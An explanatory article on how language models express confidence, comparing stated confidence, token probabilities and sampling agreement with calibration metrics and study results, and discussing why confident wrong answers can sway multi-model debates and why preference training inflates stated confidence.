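# Why confident wrong answers persuade other language models, and why stated confidence can mislead a group of them

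## What does it mean for a language model to be confident?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers often put several models, or several copies of one model, on the same question, hoping that separate attempts will expose one another's mistakes. Many of these systems also have each model state how sure it is, so that the group can give more weight to the answer most likely to be right. Whether this helps depends a good deal on what the stated confidence measures.

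Suppose a program asks three models what year Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. Model A answers that it was probably 1967. Model B also answers 1967 but says it may have the date wrong. Model C answers 1963, explains that the Swedish parliament settled the matter that year, and states 99% confidence. The program then shows each model the other two replies and asks for a final answer. A and B now write that the parliamentary date looks decisive, and all three models answer 1963. Parliament did vote in 1963, but the switch took place in September 1967. The group started with two correct answers and ended with none, although C's reply had only a plausible detail and a high stated confidence in its favor.

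### How one model comes to read another's answer

Several kinds of system use language models together. In a debate, each model reads the other models' replies and answers again. In a vote, a program counts the answers, and the models may never see each other's text. Some votes give more weight to answers that come with higher confidence. A judge model reads several candidate answers and picks or scores them. In a chain of agents (models that plan, search or run tools), one model reads another's report and continues from it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that accepts a confident claim in this way also inherits any uncertainty behind it, often without any sign of where the claim came from. In all these settings, a "peer" is another model, real or scripted, whose answer a model reads.

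The debate version has a clear historical starting point. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, took three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind the ChatGPT of that time, and had each copy answer a question alone. Their program then pasted the other copies' full replies into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated answer. It could repeat this step for as many rounds as the experimenters wanted, and they mostly ran two. (An older proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, from 2018, also goes by the name of debate, but there the models argue in front of a human judge.)

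The procedure improved accuracy. On one hundred arithmetic problems, a single copy got 67% right, a majority vote among three copies got 69%, and three copies in debate got 82%. On one hundred grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but the gap between voting and debate was no bigger than the error margins. In some cases all the copies began with wrong answers and still reached the right one, so debate can do more than spread a correct answer that one copy already had.

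Du and colleagues also noticed a milder form of the problem in the Swedish example. When the underlying model was unsure of a fact, its copies tended to give different answers, yet each copy reported high confidence when asked directly. The researchers described the copies as "agreeable". Some debates converged on a wrong answer, which the copies then confidently affirmed.

### Four signals that share a name

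Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four things. These have different sources, and a peer model can read only two of them.

| Signal | What it is | How to obtain it | Can a peer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase for how sure the model is, such as "90%" or "almost certain" | Ask for it in the prompt | Yes |
| Assertive tone | Wording that presents an answer as certain without giving a number | Score the text with a judge model or a word list | Yes |
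| Token-level confidence | The probability the model assigns, while generating, to the words or letter of its answer | Read it from the model's output probabilities | Only if a developer passes it on |
| Sampling agreement | The share of repeated answers from one model that coincide | Ask the same question many times and compare | Only if a developer passes it on |

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced stated confidence, which much of the literature calls verbalized confidence, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They trained GPT-3 to answer an arithmetic question and then give its confidence, either as a number such as "61%" or a word such as "medium". Current models do this on request. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, for example, Kim and Kang (2026) used a prompt requesting a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. The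 model generates a probability such as "0.95" as text, in the same way as it generates a year such as "1963", and nothing in the procedure forces the number to match any quantity inside the model.

One way to test whether a model's stated confidence reflects something stable is to ask for it in different formats. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three formats, using five small Qwen2.5 models and 15,000 pairs of model and question. The first asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and the second for one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and a loss of two for a wrong one. If all three formats drew on a single underlying estimate, they would put the answers in roughly the same order. But the rank correlation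 was only 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and slightly negative between numbers and passing. The numbers ran high, as stated confidence usually does, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or above, yet in 27% of those cases the same model passed. Under that scoring, answering gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a pass does not fit with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

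These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and the instability may well be worse in them than in other models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two other model families to rate the same answers under equivalent prompts. The scores changed by only 0.04 to 0.08 on average, but this moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

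Phrases can convey confidence roughly as numbers do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 models translate eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into figures between 0 and 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their figures were close to the human averages, usually a little higher. "Possible" was the least settled expression, averaging about 51 among the models and about 37 among people. So a model that reads "almost certain" in a peer's reply can interpret it as an approximate number.

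Tone is harder to pin down, because a plain sentence with no hedge ("Sweden switched in 1963") already presents its content as certain. Researchers measure it in two main ways. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model examples of hedged and unhedged wording and had it score each passage's "decisiveness" from 0 to 1. On short texts, its scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses a cruder method, counting words from a list of 65 markers of certainty, such as "definitely" and "undoubtedly", and a list of 70 hedges, such as "might" and "perhaps". The hedge list includes "likely", which Petridis and colleagues treat as a statement of probability. The border between tone and stated confidence is therefore partly a matter of convention, and model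 A's "probably 1967" could count as either.

### What the token probabilities measure

Token-level confidence starts from the model's own arithmetic. Suppose the answer is a single token $a$, say the letter B in a multiple-choice question, and $x$ is all the text before it. The model computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

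An answer $y$ of $T$ tokens has a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the ones before it. That product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x)^{1/T} = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right)^{1/T}$$

Length-normalized sequence probability puts two-word and ten-word answers on the same scale, but it still measures the probability of particular words.

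*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to the reply "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The string "Paris" alone gives a confidence of 0.5, although the model puts 0.9 on the city. Taking the root to normalize for length does not fix this. If "It's" counts as one token with probability 0.4 and "Paris" is then almost certain to follow, the normalized score of "It's Paris" is the square root of 0.4, about 0.63. The same answer now looks more confident because its first word makes the next one easy to predict. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the underlying effect, in which different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability and lower each other's share. Multiple-choice letters largely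 avoid this, which is one reason experiments use them so often.

The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and computed its length-normalized score in different contexts, for five open models and four question sets. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt the model had originally answered, though the answer and its correctness were the same. A model's probability for an answer is therefore well defined only for a given prompt.

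### Asking again, and what a peer can see

Sampling agreement avoids the wording problem by comparing meanings. The experimenter draws several answers to the same question with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share of the largest group. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in one group when each implies the other in the context of the question. They used a much smaller language model to check this, and its results matched hand labels about 93% of the time on trivia questions. (Their own measure, semantic entropy, uses the same sampling and grouping but describes how widely the probability spreads over the groups.) If model C gave 1963 in six of ten attempts, its sampling agreement would be 60%, whatever confidence it stated, but measuring this would take ten answers instead of one.

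A model that has learned a false date will tend to repeat it, so consistent answers can still be wrong. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions, and all three matched the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement is not a much better signal on harder questions. On 50 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.31 between sampling agreement and correctness, and lower correlations for stated confidence and for a measure based on token probabilities. Fifty questions are too few to rank the three measures, but none looked good enough to use alone.

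*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that people and programs downstream of a model see only the text it generates. Models A and B received C's "99%" and its unhedged wording, but not its token probabilities or any measure of how often it would have given a different year.

A developer can fill part of this gap by measuring one of the hidden signals and writing the result into the peer's prompt. Sampling works with any model that answers questions, but token probabilities are available only if the company that runs the model provides them, and companies have been restricting access. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro and stopped at 3.0 Pro, while Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. OpenAI went from listing the 20 most likely tokens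 at each position to listing 5. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that requests for token probabilities from Astra, the expensive model that takes over the claims a cheaper checker is unsure about, returned only an error message. For several of the strongest models, developers therefore have to ask the model to state its confidence or pay for repeated samples.

### Calibration and discrimination

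Whichever signal a group uses, it can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between confidence and the frequency of being right. Write $c$ for the confidence in an answer and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated when, for every level $p$,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

so that of the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

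The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is again better:

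$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} \Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

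An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The score depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so a model could add ten points to every figure it states and keep the same score.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 95% confidence each time, and gets six right. All ten answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is the difference between the stated confidence of 0.95 and the accuracy of 0.60, which is 0.35. Each right answer adds 0.05² to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.95², so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten answers, is 0.3625. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the model restates all ten answers at 60%, the ECE drops to zero and the Brier score improves to 0.24, but the AUROC is still 0.5.

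| Ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 95% | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| All at 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Right ones at 95%, wrong ones at 85% | 0.37 | 0.2905 | 1 |

The restated model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a peer decide which answer to follow, because it reports its average accuracy as its confidence for all ten answers. The model in the last row has the worst ECE of the three and is badly overconfident when it is wrong, yet a peer that trusted its answers at 95% and ignored those at 85% would never follow a wrong one. A group that has to choose between answers needs discrimination first. Calibration matters more when somebody has to decide whether the winning answer is good enough to act on.

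Real data can resemble the middle row. One component of the Brier score, resolution, is higher the more accuracy differs between confidence levels, and is zero when every answer has the same confidence. Ghosh and colleagues compared the signals on 842 questions, of which their models got about 28% right. Stated confidence, taken from the five labels and then calibrated, had an ECE of 0.037, better than the 0.070 of sampling agreement. But its resolution was half as high (0.032 against 0.064), and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). It looked well calibrated because it stayed near the overall success rate. Developers seldom publish even calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

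The AUROC pools answers to different questions, so a model can score well simply by stating lower confidence on hard questions than on easy ones. A group has to choose between answers to the same question, as models A, B and C did with 1963 and 1967. Kim and Kang ran a test closer to that choice. Over whole question sets, the stated confidence of their five models had a respectable average AUROC of 0.70. Kim and Kang then gave each model the reference answer to a question and, separately, a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and asked how probable each was. The models rated the reference answer higher by 0.056 on average. They rated the two answers equally in 46% of the pairs and the wrong answer higher in 22%, so they rated the reference answer higher in about a third.

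## How well does stated confidence track being right, compared with token probabilities?

Stated confidence does little to separate a right answer from a plausible wrong one, so a developer who can read a model's token probabilities might prefer to give those to the group. Studies from 2022 and 2023 had conflicting results. In some, token probabilities match accuracy closely. In others, stated confidence matches it better, or both do badly and repeated sampling works better than either. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different kinds of model and sometimes used the same name for different measurements.

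### The early results

The most favorable results for token probabilities come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These were base models, trained to predict text but not trained further to act as chat assistants. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest model was well calibrated on a broad collection of tasks, and even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", the model chose that option too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse.

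For questions without answer options, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" placed the model's own answer in a new prompt, asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of A, called P(True). This is a kind of self-evaluation, but it is still a token probability, since the model never writes a number. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than answers in general.

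The same researchers trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training only on trivia, the largest version had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on grade-school word problems. So the model had information that helped predict whether it would be right, but the predictions were much better on some tasks than on others.

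Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of training that rewards the replies people prefer. The letter probabilities of these models were far too extreme. A simple correction largely fixed this. It divides every raw score by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before computing the probabilities:

$$P_T(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_a / T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v / T}}$$

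The same value, $T = 2.5$, worked on three sets of questions. Suppose a question has two options with raw scores 5 apart. The model gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 99.3% at $T = 1$ and 88% at $T = 2.5$. With two options, this correction never changes how the answers rank by confidence, so it improves calibration without changing discrimination.

At that time, models had to be trained to state their confidence. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, training it to state its average accuracy on each type of question as its confidence. The model could therefore learn which types of question it tended to get wrong, but it was not directly taught which individual answers were wrong. On new questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better),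 against 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens. On multiplication and division questions with a single right answer, token probability did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155. Giving the same confidence for every one of those questions scored 0.153, so the model's stated confidence was no better than a constant guess.

The prime-number result makes sense because there are 46 primes below 208. A model that was certain to name a prime, but had no preference among them, would give each one a probability of about 2%. Its token-level confidence would be very low even though its answers were always right. Stated confidence can instead describe the chance that the answer is right, regardless of how many other answers would also be correct.

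### Chat models and the ten-sample substitute

The best-known evidence in favor of stated confidence comes from chat models, which can give a confidence figure without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, they reported that the models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their conditional probabilities, often with half the calibration error.

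But many of the companies did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers instead used agreement among ten sampled replies to each question. The table gives the expected calibration error for two of the models, first with this measure and then with two ways of asking the model to state its confidence.

| Model and questions | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
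|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science exams | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, trivia | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, science exams | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, misconceptions | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

In the last column, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest one. On the harder questions, this helped much more than simply asking for a number. Naming alternatives seems to make the model less likely to give any one guess a probability near 100%.

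The advantage was mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured something closer to discrimination: how accurate the remaining answers were as they dropped the least confident ones. On trivia, GPT-4 scored 0.950 with sampling and 0.937 when it stated its confidence in a single guess. On misconceptions, stated confidence scored much higher than sampling, 0.622 to 0.462. For Claude 1, sampling scored higher on all three question sets. These scores also depend on accuracy, and each method chose its own answer (the most common of ten replies, or the model's stated best guess), so part of any difference may come from the answers rather than the confidence estimates.

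A month later, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. It tested five models on eight question sets, including arithmetic, law, ethics and puzzles about dates. The models mostly stated their confidence in multiples of five between 80% and 100%. GPT-4 did best, with an average calibration error of 0.180 and an average AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3.5 had 0.377 and 0.551, so its confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

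One of their results is an extreme case of calibration without discrimination. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step on grade-school word problems, got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but a peer could not use its stated confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

When Xiong and colleagues sampled five replies from GPT-3.5 and measured their agreement, the AUROC on the word problems rose from 0.548 to 0.927. Calculation errors tend to differ, so wrong answers seldom agree. The gain was smaller elsewhere, with professional law reaching only 0.656, and the average over five question sets rose from 0.564 to 0.730. Methods that used the model's internal probabilities did only a little better than methods that used text alone. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.522 with text alone and 0.605 with internal probabilities, which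 is still poor.

The two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Xiong and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses in a single reply. This gave an average calibration error of 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 from measuring agreement across five samples, and it needed one reply instead of five. Sampling was better at identifying wrong answers in this comparison, with an AUROC of 0.730 against 0.652.

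### The same answer under three prompts

A proper comparison of stated confidence with token-level confidence requires keeping the answer fixed. Kim and Kang's experiment, in which they scored fixed answers after different prompts, also provides this comparison. They used five models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four question sets. In all 20 combinations, the stated probabilities and the verdicts on correctness also stayed the same, and only the text before the answer changed.

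Kim and Kang used three contexts. One was the bare question followed by "Answer:". Another moved "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply. The last was the prompt that had actually produced the answer, including its request for a probability. These are the averages over the 20 combinations:

| Confidence in the same answers | Calibration error (ECE) | Discrimination (AUROC) |
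|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token-level, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token-level, with "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token-level, after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence appears to discriminate better than token probabilities, by an AUROC of 0.702 to 0.568, when the token probabilities are computed after the bare question. The result reverses when they are computed after the original prompt, although the answers and stated figures are the same. The token-level AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, so the original prompt changed which answers ranked as more likely, as well as raising the token-level scores.

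To see how large the effect is, take the gap between the two signals on some measure $M$:

$$g = M(\text{stated}) - M(\text{token-level})$$

Switching from the bare question to the original prompt changed the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities. For calibration error, the gap changed by 0.287 on average, compared with an average size of 0.304 before the switch. For AUROC, it changed by 0.189, compared with 0.145 before. The choice of prompt therefore mattered about as much as the difference researchers were trying to measure. On each measure, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the statistical intervals supported a winner under both prompts.

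The token-level calibration averages in the table are almost identical, but the errors behind them run in opposite directions. The average score of about 0.15 after the bare question was usually too low, and the 0.73 after the original prompt was too high in every combination. A score of 0.15 is closer for a model that gets 30% of the questions right, and 0.73 is closer for one that gets 70% right. Accordingly, the original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above one half, and in none where it was below. The better-calibrated prompt for a given model can therefore depend on whether the test questions are easy or hard.

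Kim and Kang then added the parts of the original prompt one at a time. Moving the word "Answer:" changed little. An instruction to give only a short answer made most of the difference, turning an AUROC advantage of 0.153 for stated confidence into a disadvantage of 0.019. The full prompt, which also requested a probability, increased the disadvantage only to 0.055. The short-answer instruction probably matters because, after a bare question, a chat model gives much of its probability to full sentences, so a two-word answer scores low whether or not it is right. When the models were given lettered options instead, the choice of prompt changed the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal had the higher AUROC.

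The effect also appeared in four larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, though all of the tests used short English answers without step-by-step reasoning. The effect explains how two careful comparisons can reach opposite conclusions. It can't explain every older disagreement, because Tian and colleagues used samples instead of token probabilities, and the prime-number questions that favored stated confidence had many right answers. But it means that a claim such as "stated confidence is better calibrated" is incomplete without the prompt, the questions and the measure.

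### How far the two signals drift apart

Stated confidence can be judged by whether it agrees with the model's own probabilities, as well as by whether the answer is right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this agreement in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It uses eight tasks with a fixed set of answers, from judging grammar to exam questions, and compares each model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, with the probability of its chosen answer among the permitted ones.

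Stated confidence and token-level confidence correlated at 0.48 when each was averaged over a whole task for each model and prompt. Across individual answers, the average correlation was only 0.135, and a linear relationship that weak accounts for less than 2% of the variation. So a model that states high confidence across a task may well have high token-level confidence there too, but its stated confidence in a particular answer predicts its token-level confidence in that answer very poorly.

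Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, stated confidence that was farther from their actual success rate, with a calibration error of 0.287 compared with 0.191 for base models. Their stated confidence correlated slightly more strongly with their token probabilities (0.172 against 0.118), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Much of the weak connection comes from how little the stated scores vary. If a model states 9 or 10 for nearly everything, its scores can't reflect differences between answers. Zhang and colleagues found higher correlations where the stated scores were more spread out, and a small test in the same paper suggests that such scores may also be more useful as voting weights. But the more spread-out scores were also farther from the token probabilities in absolute terms. Criticism, praise and irrelevant text in the prompt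 all raised the stated scores and weakened their connection to the token probabilities. An explicit instruction to report the model's final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

Stated confidence and token probabilities can agree closely even when a model is often wrong. On one of the eight tasks, which is about humorous changes to names, the two agreed unusually well although accuracy was fairly low, perhaps because both followed how familiar a name looked. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral, also found that the models strongly overstated their confidence and that token probabilities only partly explained it.

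Stated confidence varies least in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of cases when asked only for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, did so for 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the spread of probability over the possible first tokens of the reply and 0.805 for a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations. The model's internal state evidently contained information about its mistakes that its stated confidence did not reflect.

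Training can move some of that information into the text. Cacioli counted how many of ten sampled answers to each question were right and fine-tuned the model to state a matching percentage. The version registered in advance failed, with an AUROC of 0.509, because a filter had removed almost every example of low confidence. Without the filter, the AUROC reached 0.774, which is better than the first-token measure. The trained model stated either 5% or 95% nearly every time, however, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 percentage points. (The paper also lists an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. That score comes from counting correct samples, which requires the answer key, so no working system could use it.)

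### Token probabilities during a debate

All of these measurements concern a model answering by itself. In a debate, most of the text is argument, and its token probabilities might indicate whether the reasoning is sound. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) recorded token probabilities while two copies of GPT-4o-mini discussed how to grade student essays. A "Constructor" argued for a range of scores with evidence from the essay, and an "Auditor" looked for flaws in the argument. GPT-5-mini rated each contribution on how well it followed its instructions, justified its claims and used evidence, and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence.

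Higher token-level confidence was modestly correlated with better ratings, with an average rank correlation of 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. The AUROC for detecting critical failures was 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the strongest result for each rating.

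The weaker signal for the Auditor makes it harder to use token probabilities to decide which side of a debate to trust. The Auditor's probabilities also ran about 0.05 lower through the middle of the replies, possibly because there are more ways to criticize an argument than to continue one. A program that compared the raw averages would therefore tend to favor the model that proposed an answer over the model that challenged it, even when the challenge was sound.

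The experiment covers one task, one debating model and one judge. It shows that token probabilities can help predict how another model will rate an argument, but the reported results do not relate those probabilities to the accuracy of the debate's final grade.

### Where each signal is more useful

Neither signal is better in every case. Token-level confidence is the better choice when the answer is a letter or a short fixed phrase and the developer can compute it under the prompt that produced the answer. It is also clearly better for small models that state 95% or 100% whatever the question. But a cut-off chosen under one prompt will not work under another, and the signal is risky for checking a peer's answer. Kim and Kang found that, under the original prompt, the answer a model had produced from that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average than the answer it had produced from a different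 prompt. A model that scored its peers' answers this way could favor its own simply because it had just generated it.

Stated confidence is more useful when a question has many acceptable answers, or when the model's provider doesn't release token probabilities. On factual questions, asking a chat model for several guesses with a probability for each can give fairly well-calibrated figures in one reply. On arithmetic, and perhaps on other problems where wrong answers vary between samples, measuring how often repeated samples agree is worth the extra computation.

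Combining stated confidence with agreement across repeated answers can also work worse than using agreement alone. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question five times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than simple agreement did on five of six question sets. On the sixth, a set of grade-school word problems, the AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.410, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones.

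### Has the problem shrunk in newer models?

The easiest calibration figures to find for recent frontier models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, computes a calibration error from the confidence each model states. It uses the root-mean-square version, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and so counts large gaps more heavily than the ECE does:

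$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left( \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right)^2}$$

The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026, including these:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (with reasoning) | 34.4 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 |
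| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 |

The strongest models had much smaller errors than the weakest, but their errors were still very large, at around 50 percentage points. Higher accuracy alone could explain most of the improvement, even if the models' stated confidence hadn't changed. A model that states 90% for every answer has an error of 85 points if it gets 5% of the questions right, and 45 points if it gets 45% right. Claude Opus 4.6's error was 37 points lower than Llama 4 Maverick's, and its accuracy was 29 points higher. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference in accuracy was larger than the difference in error. So these figures are weak evidence that better models have become more cautious about the questions they get wrong.

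Some of the error may come from wrong official answers in the exam. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and counts as overconfident. That would inflate the figures somewhat, but two subjects could hardly account for errors this large. Question difficulty matters more. A model that states 90% confidence on both easy and very hard questions looks far worse on the hard ones, so these errors can't be compared with GPT-4's average of 0.180 on the easier tasks of 2023.

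The February figures also predate newer models, which answer many more of the exam's questions correctly. That should lower their calibration error even if they state the same confidence as before. Checking whether stated confidence itself has improved would require the AUROC, or at least the accuracy at each level of confidence, and these leaderboard figures include neither. The companies' own reports seldom provide this information, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report did document how training with human feedback affected calibration.

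## Why do models say they are surer than they should be?

Researchers have looked for the causes of this overconfidence in the text models learn from, the training that turns them into assistants, and the tests developers use to compare them. In 2026, several groups also traced how models internally produce a confidence figure. Their results suggest that models have more information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence conveys.

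### Habits learned from human text

A model states its confidence by generating text, so it can learn which figures to give from how people write. People like round numbers and tend to write about things they think they know. Someone who doesn't know when Sweden switched to driving on the right rarely posts a guess and says they are 10% sure of it. A model that imitates this kind of text would give high, round figures whatever the question. Xiong and colleagues suggested imitation as a possible reason why the models they tested favored such figures.

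Imitation probably explains the round numbers better than it explains how high they are. Base models learn by imitating text, so if imitation fully explained the high numbers, base models should state numbers as high as chat models do. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had both kinds of model rate their chance of solving a problem before trying it. Base Llama 3.1 8B averaged at most 52% on any of four question sets, and base Qwen2.5 7B at most 67%. The instruction-tuned versions of both averaged about 88%. Mistral 7B, the third family, showed no clear rise, so later training doesn't always raise stated confidence.

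### Rewards for high confidence

Many chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. The developer then trains the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives confident replies higher scores, the chat model will learn to sound confident.

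OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave early evidence that reinforcement learning harms calibration. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave each answer to a multiple-choice question closely matched how often that answer was right. Afterwards, the match was much worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the plots.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why the earlier stage tends to produce good calibration. Pretraining minimizes this loss, where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's:

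$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Training a model to predict text tends to remove overconfidence, because if the model's highest probabilities are too high, scaling them down lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning maximizes a different score, which may not penalize overconfidence.

The GPT-4 plots concern token-level confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the stated confidence of two models before and after preference training. On common-sense questions, the models gave a wide range of scores from 0 to 10 before the training and mostly gave scores near the top after it.

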